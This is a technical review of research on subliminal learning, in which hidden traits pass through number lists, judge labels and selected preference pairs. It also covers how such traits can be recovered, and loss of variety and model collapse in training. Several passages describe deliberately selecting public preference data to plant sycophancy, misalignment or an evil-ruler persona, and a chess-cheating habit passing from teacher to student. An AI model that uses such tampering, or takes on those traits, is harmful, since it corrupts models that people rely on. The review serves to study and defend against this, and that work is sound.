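Van der Weijden and colleagues used open models for their replication because the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service is no longer available. They found a strong effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Preferences for politicians transferred better than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But when the teacher's favourite was an elephant, a dog or a tiger, the Qwen student named it less often than the control did. Training also damaged the Qwen student more generally. Only about half of its answers to the animal questions were valid, down from 99%.

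Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that Ministral's resistance may point to a way of avoiding the problem. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that two Llama 3 models that barely changed under the usual training method picked up the preference from the same data when the researchers trained a different set of weights. A failed transfer can therefore result from the training method, so it doesn't show that the data is clean.

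Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simple trait. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*, using Qwen models as both teachers and students.

| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to general instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
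| Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% for male names |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game that can't be won fairly | 100,000 number lists | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

These results answer much of the objection about simple traits, but the conditions favoured transfer. In the last two rows, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, which carry far more information than the text alone that a preference pair provides. When Dubiński and colleagues used only text, the student needed 4.5 million number lists to pick up the French habit. The habit then appeared in 17.0% of answers to prompts with female names at one checkpoint and 8.5% at the last.

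Letter counting transferred through text alone. The 59.8% in the table comes from a setup that trained only the model's attention layers, which is unusual. With a more standard setup, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on ordinary answers scored 26.6%.

### A judge that only chooses

In all these experiments, the teacher writes the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether a judge can pass on a trait when the student writes all of that text. Student and judge were both Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt, the student wrote five number lists. The judge calculated how likely each list was under a system prompt about loving cats and under a neutral one. The list whose probability the cat prompt raised most became the chosen answer, and the one it raised least (or lowered most) became the rejected one.

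Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They compared both with a control student whose judge had no favourite. They asked each student to pick its favourite from five animals and recorded the probability of each option. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's favourite, on the paper's own scale, and the gap between the two students.

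| Judge's favourite | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Gap, first round | Gap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per comparison. The judge's choice can carry more than that, because picking a best and a worst list out of five allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. But the gap columns isolate the single bit, since the two students trained on the same pairs and only the labels differed. The labels alone clearly shifted the student for cats and lions but barely did for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues can only guess that the judge's initial preference for each animal matters.

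In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists, the judge chose again and training continued. The paper's abstract mentions an effect that strengthens over repeated rounds, but with DPO it weakened for all three animals. It strengthened only with SFT on the selected lists, where the gap for lions grew from 2.26 to 3.72. (What happens over many generations of training is a separate question.)

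The method also needs the judge's internal probabilities, but most judges in practice give only a verdict. Magistrali and colleagues therefore tried a judge that compared two lists and picked one. They counted how often the student trained on the judge's labels liked the target animal more than the student trained on reversed labels did. No effect would give 50%. The figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the preference moved in the wrong direction. With a judge that had learned the preference through training and also had the system prompt, they were 2%, 84% and 62%.

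Subtracting the neutral judge's score matters too, because it removes everything except the bias, and there is no reason to do that in an ordinary pipeline. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left the subtraction out. They used reinforcement learning on students with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which wrote invented words or numbers and received the judge's log-probability for each text as the reward. They then compared pairs of students whose judges had different favourite animals. In 17 of 46 valid setups, the students' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges' favourites.

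The shifts were small, with a typical one changing the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 7%. The students' answers changed in only two of the 12 setups where Kim and Choi sampled them, and neither change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers changed the choices implied by a Qwen student's probabilities by at most about one percentage point. The results are evidence that an ordinary score can carry a hidden preference, but the judge had to report log-probabilities, and the effect looks minor so far.

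### Hidden effects in ordinary preference pairs

The second extension starts from an existing preference dataset, so it doesn't need a biased teacher to write or label anything. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) use a method called logit-linear selection, in which a model estimates how far each pair leans towards a chosen trait and the pairs that lean furthest are kept. They leave out pairs that relate directly to the trait and train a student on the remaining selected pairs with DPO. By choosing different subsets, they made students favour a particular animal, answer in a language absent from the data or take on the persona of an evil ruler.

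The explanation rests on an observed regularity in language models. The log-probability of an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is roughly the product of two vectors:

$$\log \Pr(r\mid s,p)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ the prompt and answer together, each with around 10,000 coordinates. Adding "you love owls" to the system prompt moves $\phi$ in some direction $v$. Training on a preference pair pushes the student along the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected answer's. If that difference points even slightly along $v$, the student behaves a little more as if it had the owl prompt.

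Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in MIT lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe the result as many weak correlations adding up. Suppose each selected pair pushes the student 0.05 units towards the trait and 1 unit in some random direction. After 100 pairs, the push towards the trait is 5, while the random pushes mostly cancel and leave about 10. After 10,000 pairs, the push towards the trait is 500 and the random pushes leave about 100. Each pair looks like an ordinary question with two ordinary answers, so reading them one at a time reveals very little.

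The same reasoning could explain why effects cross model families. If different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways, a subset that leans towards a trait in one model will lean towards it in others. Hu and colleagues provide good evidence for such transfer. They used OLMo 2 1B to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in the Tülu 2.5 preference data, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in OLMo 2 1B and in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Randomly selected pairs had less effect in every case.

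If this theory were the whole explanation, traits should also pass between model families through number lists, but they mostly don't. Ordinary preference data may carry traits across families more easily because it covers many subjects and involves more of what models have in common.

Both results depend on much stronger selection than developers ordinarily use. Hu and colleagues kept about 3% of the available pairs, chosen because they favoured the trait. A developer is unlikely to do that by accident, so the immediate concern is someone deliberately tampering with a public dataset.

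However, labelling answers by which model wrote them can push training in a consistent direction without any selection, because even a small average difference between the two models adds up over the dataset, like the 0.05 in the example. This follows from the theory, but the experiments so far concern planted traits. In the closest one, by Feng and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B wrote the chosen answers with a prompt about loving owls and the rejected answers without it. Training on the pairs that leaned furthest towards owls transferred the trait more strongly than training on a random set of the same size.

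### Cautious training can strengthen the effect

Feng and colleagues report that several forms of regularization, methods that limit how freely a model adapts to its training data, increase hidden effects. A developer might use these methods hoping to reduce such effects by keeping the student close to its starting point.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. After full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. It did so 87% of the time when they trained a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on that can change the model in only a few directions. In larger adapters, penalising the size of the change also strengthened the transfer. More data strengthened it too, and with 500,000 different lists even full fine-tuning passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a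 small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

In experiments with preference data, the strength of the acquired trait depended on $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how closely the student stays to the reference model. On pairs selected to favour owls, the student barely acquired the owl preference at a $\beta$ of 0.02, and raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the preference stronger.

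Feng and colleagues suggest that a fondness for cats is a simple change to a model, and that regularization favours simple ways of fitting the data. A more complicated trait might need more freedom. They also report each setup at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the figures show what can happen more than what usually happens. The finding on adapter size is disputed for preference data. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the reverse trend with DPO on selected pairs, in which larger adapters transferred more.

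### Putting hidden effects into words

Individual examples give little away, but a dataset as a whole can contain enough information to identify the trait. Hu and colleagues show this for number lists from a teacher with a system prompt $s^*$. If the original model tries to predict the lists under some other system prompt $s$, its average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s\big)$$

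The KL divergence is zero when $s=s^*$ and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited data, the prompt that best predicts the data is therefore the one that produced it.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues built an approximate search called SALVE. It first learns a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that replaces a written system prompt and makes the training data as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model answers one sentence at a time, and the search keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

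SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The best existing method did so in 7 runs, and seven other existing methods never did. SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that had not changed a Llama student model.

For preference data, the search is for the prompt that gives the lowest DPO loss. Hu and colleagues ran it three times with each of the five models on the sycophancy and misalignment subsets. They then used a second model to guess from each recovered prompt how a student's behaviour would change. For most of the models, at least one run gave a prompt that revealed the trait, while prompts from randomly selected pairs almost never did. Single runs were less dependable. For the sycophancy data, one prompt recovered with OLMo 3 7B was about avoiding anything negative and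 only paying compliments, but one recovered with Qwen 2.5 7B specified only a friendly, playful tone.

A developer could run such a search before training. With strong-over-weak pairs, it would probably find the obvious differences first, such as longer or better organised answers, because these predict the labels best. These differences could easily mask a faint preference, and Hu and colleagues did not test this case.

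### Which strong-over-weak recipes meet the conditions

The risk depends mainly on whether the student shares its starting weights with the model that writes or judges the answers. This can happen when a developer builds an older and a newer model from the same checkpoint, then uses the newer model's answers as the chosen ones when training the older. The transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that such a pair meets the condition. A shared brand name isn't enough, because models of different sizes normally have separate weights. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from 8-billion-parameter judges to their small students, even within the same family.

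The Olmo 3 recipe does not meet the condition, because Qwen3 models wrote the answers and the student is an Olmo model. The Tülu student that Geng and colleagues trained on Qwen 2.5 answers does not meet it either. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar combination with the letter-counting trait. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers counted 9.5% of examples correctly, compared with 9.3% for its control and 80.9% when they trained it on the task directly. Visible bias can still pass from Qwen to Olmo, and so can effects like those of the selected Tülu pairs, which also changed OLMo 3 7B.

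Some remedies for style shortcuts make it more likely that the student shares a base model with the source of its preference data. In RLCD, one model writes both answers under different instructions. If the student starts from that same model, the setup resembles the owl experiment, with the instruction in place of the owl prompt. A student that judges its own samples also shares its weights with the judge. A judge from an unrelated model family avoids this overlap and still leaves both answers in the student's own style.

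## Loss of variety after one round of training

A loss of variety shows up only across many answers, whereas a reader can sometimes spot a false story or a borrowed habit in just one. "Time is a river" is a good reply to someone who asks a chatbot for a metaphor about time, but a model that gives it to almost everyone has lost variety. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Both SFT and preference training can cause it, with human labels as well as AI feedback, and repeated rounds of training on model output may add to it. Strong-over-weak pairs are a further concern because a single model often writes every chosen answer.

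### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure variety by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and averaged the variety within each set of 16. They also took one answer to each prompt and measured the variety across prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt would score low on the first measure but could still score high on the second.

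Either comparison can look at different properties of the text.

- For wording, researchers count distinct sequences of words and correct for length.
- For content, they turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the average similarity between answers from 1.
- For viewpoint, a classifier checks whether sentences from different answers agree or contradict each other. More contradictions count as more variety.

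Some studies instead report an effective number of different answers, calculated from the entropy of the distribution. Two equally common answers count as 2, while an 80/20 split between them counts as about 1.65.

These measures can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared Olmo 3 Think with its base model on prompts for short stories. The score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for content fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model used more varied language to tell more similar stories. The viewpoint measure is the hardest to interpret, because contradictory answers may reflect either a range of opinions or plain inconsistency, and the score doesn't show which opinions have disappeared.

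### Why the training target is narrow

The goal behind DPO, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, also explains the narrowing. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The best solution, which the DPO derivation took as known, is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

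where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is the best, solve it for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the first formula:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta=0.1$. The best model then gives the higher-reward answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 means that about 73% of labellers prefer the higher-reward answer, yet the model would almost never give the answer that the other 27% prefer. With $\beta=1$, the odds would be 2.7 to 1, the same as the split among the labellers.

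Real training stops short of this optimum. If the log-ratios for the two answers are +2 and −3, the student is halfway to the optimum's difference of 10, and the odds are about 150 to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. An answer with a 1 in 22,000 chance meets that condition, but few users would ever see it.

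Equal rewards don't restore variety either, because the formula then keeps the starting model's proportions. If the starting model uses one correct solution 99 times as often as another, so does the model that maximises the objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) therefore argues that the narrowing comes from the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimises it.

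The formula suggests that a larger $\beta$ would preserve more variety but keep the student close to a starting model that answers less well. Kirk and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning and found that a larger penalty reduced both performance and the variety of answers to each prompt. So the formula explains why the target is narrow, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of changing $\beta$ in practice.

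### How much variety each stage removes

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and content. Summaries of different posts lost less variety, and their measured variety of viewpoint hardly changed. People labelled all the comparisons, so the loss of variety didn't depend on AI feedback. In a separate test on following general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short answers.

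That study compared the final model with the SFT model, so its results leave out any variety already lost during SFT. Two later studies used the base model for comparison. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in content remained.

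| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | n/a |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT caused the largest single loss of variety in all three models. The Think model learned from the reasoning of only two teachers, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its steep loss to this. The Instruct model started from the Think SFT model, trained on added answers from several other models, and regained much of the lost variety. SFT evidently doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models can be too varied as well as too uniform, and that SFT can move both kinds towards the target.

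Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instruction-following. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, so different users get more similar stories, but a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

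Narrowing also reduces the accuracy gained by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics problems, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its answers hardly differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

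### Similarity between models

Different chatbots may give much the same answers, so a user who finds one repetitive may not get more variety by switching to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

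These figures need a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request have a lot in common. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers drawn at random from the whole collection, though they describe it in their revised text as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the original answers and looked for pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. Even those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. The effect is therefore real on this measure but much smaller than it first appeared.

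Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors directly and found a river in 90% of the original answers about time and in 81% of answers from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people still do. Schaeffer's group tried a small survey but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

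Neither study identifies the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination from synthetic text. If many developers take their chosen answers from the same popular teacher, their student models might well become more alike, but this is a guess.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the narrowing comes from the labels. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues express this by adding a term to the reward:

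$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. The more probable answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to calculate the probabilities.

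Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7. If one of two equally good answers is twice as likely at the start, the best model prefers it by $2^{6.7}$, or about 100 to 1. (The example is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, not that of the whole answer.)

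The HelpSteer result is good evidence that predictable answers get higher helpfulness ratings. It's weaker evidence of a bias towards predictability, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The results of Awuni and colleagues on predictable text suggest that AI judges could have a similar preference.

### What one teacher might add

When labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, an annotator's taste can't affect them. The typicality effect can then come only from the answers themselves, for instance if the larger model writes more predictable text than the smaller one. But learning one model's habits may also make the student's answers less varied.

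When two outside models write the answers, the best student's probability for each answer is proportional to its starting probability times $(\pi_c/\pi_r)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the stronger and weaker models' probabilities for that answer. Suppose the untrained student and the weaker model each compare time to a river in half their answers and to a thief in the other half, while the stronger model uses the river in 60% of its answers and the thief in the rest. With $\beta=0.1$, the best student favours the river by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so a slight preference in the stronger model could become a near-certainty in the student.

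The same formula can also give the opposite result. If the weaker model writes about the river 80% of the time, the river is less common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. The best student is then about 18,000 times more likely to write about the thief than the river, although its teacher usually writes about rivers. Strong-over-weak data can therefore move a student away from the most common answer, but at the optimum the student still gives one answer almost every time instead of a mixture.

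The Olmo 3 results offer some evidence about real training. The labels in Think's preference data depended only on which model wrote each answer, and DPO reduced the variety of Think's answers by 4 points. Instruct, whose data also included pairs that a judge had labelled, lost 23 points. Think had far less variety than Instruct before DPO, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in losses mainly to that. The comparison therefore doesn't show that authorship labels reduce variety less. On three mathematics and coding tasks, Think's answers became slightly more varied after DPO.

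Another study by the same group is closer to the teacher-over-student design. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama and OLMo models to summarise news articles. A larger teacher wrote every chosen summary, and the dataset's own reference summaries served as the rejected ones. This gave the best scores from a judge model, but the researchers also report mode collapse. The students had already gone through SFT on the same teacher's summaries, so either stage could have caused the collapse.

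No study appears to have isolated the effect of having one model write every chosen answer. A clean test would compare chosen answers from one model with chosen answers from several equally good models, keeping the student, the prompts and the rejected answers the same. It would also need a version with human labels, since training on those reduces variety too.

Variety may not increase in proportion to the number of teachers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that drawing a fixed number of answers from more than two models did not increase variety, but choosing the most suitable model for each question did. The experiment sampled answers without training a student on them.

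### Training for variety

Developers can also choose pairs that reward variety directly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this in four steps.

1. Sample many answers to a prompt from the student.
2. Score them with a reward model, and set aside a group of good answers and a group of bad ones.
3. Choose the most unusual of the good answers and reject the most common of the bad ones.
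4. Train on the resulting pairs with ordinary DPO.

To test the method, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, the model named more than a tenth of them Astrid. In the online versions of the method, the student model kept writing new answers for the preference pairs as it trained.

| Training | Unique names, cities and occupations, average | Quality score |
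|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 |
| Diverse preference optimization | 45.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| Online diverse preference optimization | 54.1% | 0.141 |

The results on full stories were more modest. One setting gave 4% more distinct words than DPO at nearly the same quality. The most extreme setting gave 30% more, but its quality score fell below the untrained model's. A developer would also have to adapt the method for strong-over-weak pairs, because it needs several answers to choose from, and recipes for these pairs usually collect one from each model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists related methods that give unusual answers more weight or reward novelty and surprise.

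Another approach changes the penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the student's own answers, so it increases only slightly when the student drops one of the starting model's answers. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so dropping any of them incurs a large penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends DPO to other such penalties. Lanchantin and colleagues summarise the results of this line of work as a trade-off, in which reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the least variety, and forward KL gave more variety but lower accuracy. GX-Chen et al. found that neither penalty was enough on its own. They rescale the rewards so that every kind of high-reward answer keeps a substantial probability, and report gains in both variety and performance.

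*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal to split the KL penalty into two terms, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the student close to the starting model. If these have weights $a$ and $b$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{b/a}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{a}\right)$$

Setting both weights to 0.1 gives the usual formula. Doubling only $a$ reduces the odds in the earlier example from 22,000 to 1 to about 150 to 1. It also replaces each starting probability with its square root, which makes rare answers more likely, whether they are original or nonsensical.

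Preference data could also record disagreement, which labels based on authorship do not contain. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each item, and found that reward models and AI judges matched people less well where people disagreed. They did not test whether training a model on these judgements makes its answers more varied. The formula suggests that such labels would not be enough by themselves to preserve variety. If 14 of 25 people prefer the river and 11 the thief, a reward that fits this split exactly still gives the trained model odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the river at $\beta=0.1$.

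### Asking for variety

A narrowed model often retains answers it no longer gives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts that call for an even choice between options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the options' log-probabilities differed by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, can't make up for a gap that large.

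Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the range of answers that the model can still describe. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, for example, the user asks for five, with a probability for each. On the poem task, Tülu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after DPO with this method, compared with 24% with ordinary requests. Human raters also saw more variety, but for jokes most of the gain came from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, variety was rated 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 for a request with probabilities.

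Rewording the prompt can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried variations such as telling models to write as a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't undo the loss, but the only prompting change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning.

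These techniques are also useful for making training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 mathematics questions, then trained small Qwen models on worked solutions to them. Models trained on questions from ordinary requests averaged 30.6% on three tests, below the 32.8% they scored before training. Those trained on questions from the best version of verbalized sampling averaged 37.5%.

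## Repeated generations of training on model output

A model trained on another model's answers can later supply the answers used to train a third. This can also happen unplanned, when people post a model's text online and developers collect it to train the next model. Errors can then carry over from one generation to the next, and so can a loss of variety. The best-known prediction about such loops is model collapse, in which each generation is worse than the last until the models are useless.

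### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute collapse mainly to sampling. A finite sample of a model's output misses some rare cases, so the next model isn't trained on them and can't reproduce them. Limits of the model and the training method also add errors.

The standard example uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, and draw 100 new numbers from the curve with that mean and variance. Then discard the old numbers and repeat. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, it comes out slightly too small, because that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With $n$ numbers per generation, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

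$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

For $n=100$, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation, which leaves about 37% after 100 generations.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero in any single chain of generations. The random changes multiply, so a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by a single chain, since a developer trains only one.

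The process is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of generations before the variance becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. When they treat a model as a simple table of word frequencies, a word that appears 1,000 times in the original data has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that appears 10 times, the guaranteed chance is only about 10%.

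Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The researchers measured perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any of the original data, performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

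The generated text moved towards passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also included some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The narrowing may be partly due to the researchers generating text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling at random.

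These models learned by plain imitation. The experiments used no preference pairs, and nobody selected the better outputs.

### Replacing data and adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards all earlier data. In practice, developers keep their old datasets, and earlier web text remains available. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing earlier data with each generation's output and adding the output to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. Prediction error on the original kind of story rose when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

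Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an equally large synthetic set. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple linear model explains the difference. Each generation adds some random error to the fit. If generation $i$ trains on $i$ equal batches and only the newest is fresh output, that batch shifts the fit by about $1/i$ as much as it would alone, so it adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. Over all generations, the total is at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. The table shows this total, with an upper bound in the last column.

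| Generations | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in the bell-curve example. With accumulation and 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters over ten generations, starting from NVIDIA's instruction-following dataset HelpSteer2. Error rose sharply with replacement but stayed stable with accumulation.

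Accumulating data makes each training run larger than the last, so the researchers also tested a fixed budget, training each model on a sample of constant size from the growing pool. Error rose more than with full accumulation but usually levelled off.

Accumulation doesn't always prevent the loss of detail. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model that generates faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes a less favourable language-model test, in which every round used 30% synthetic and 70% external data. Over three rounds, a 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.1% to 18.9%, and its answers became less varied.

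### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about whether collapse is a serious threat partly because they use the word for different things. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under some, collapse means that error grows without limit, while under others it means any increase in error, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of false ones.

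Two groups disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In the graph, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had levelled off.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider runaway error unlikely for models trained on large mixtures of old, new, real and synthetic data. They take the loss of rare material more seriously, though they say nobody knows how much will be lost or how fast. Another paper titled *Position* (2026) raises the same concern about minority languages and dialects, which are already rare in training data. It adds that filters for synthetic text may remove authentic but unusual writing by mistake.

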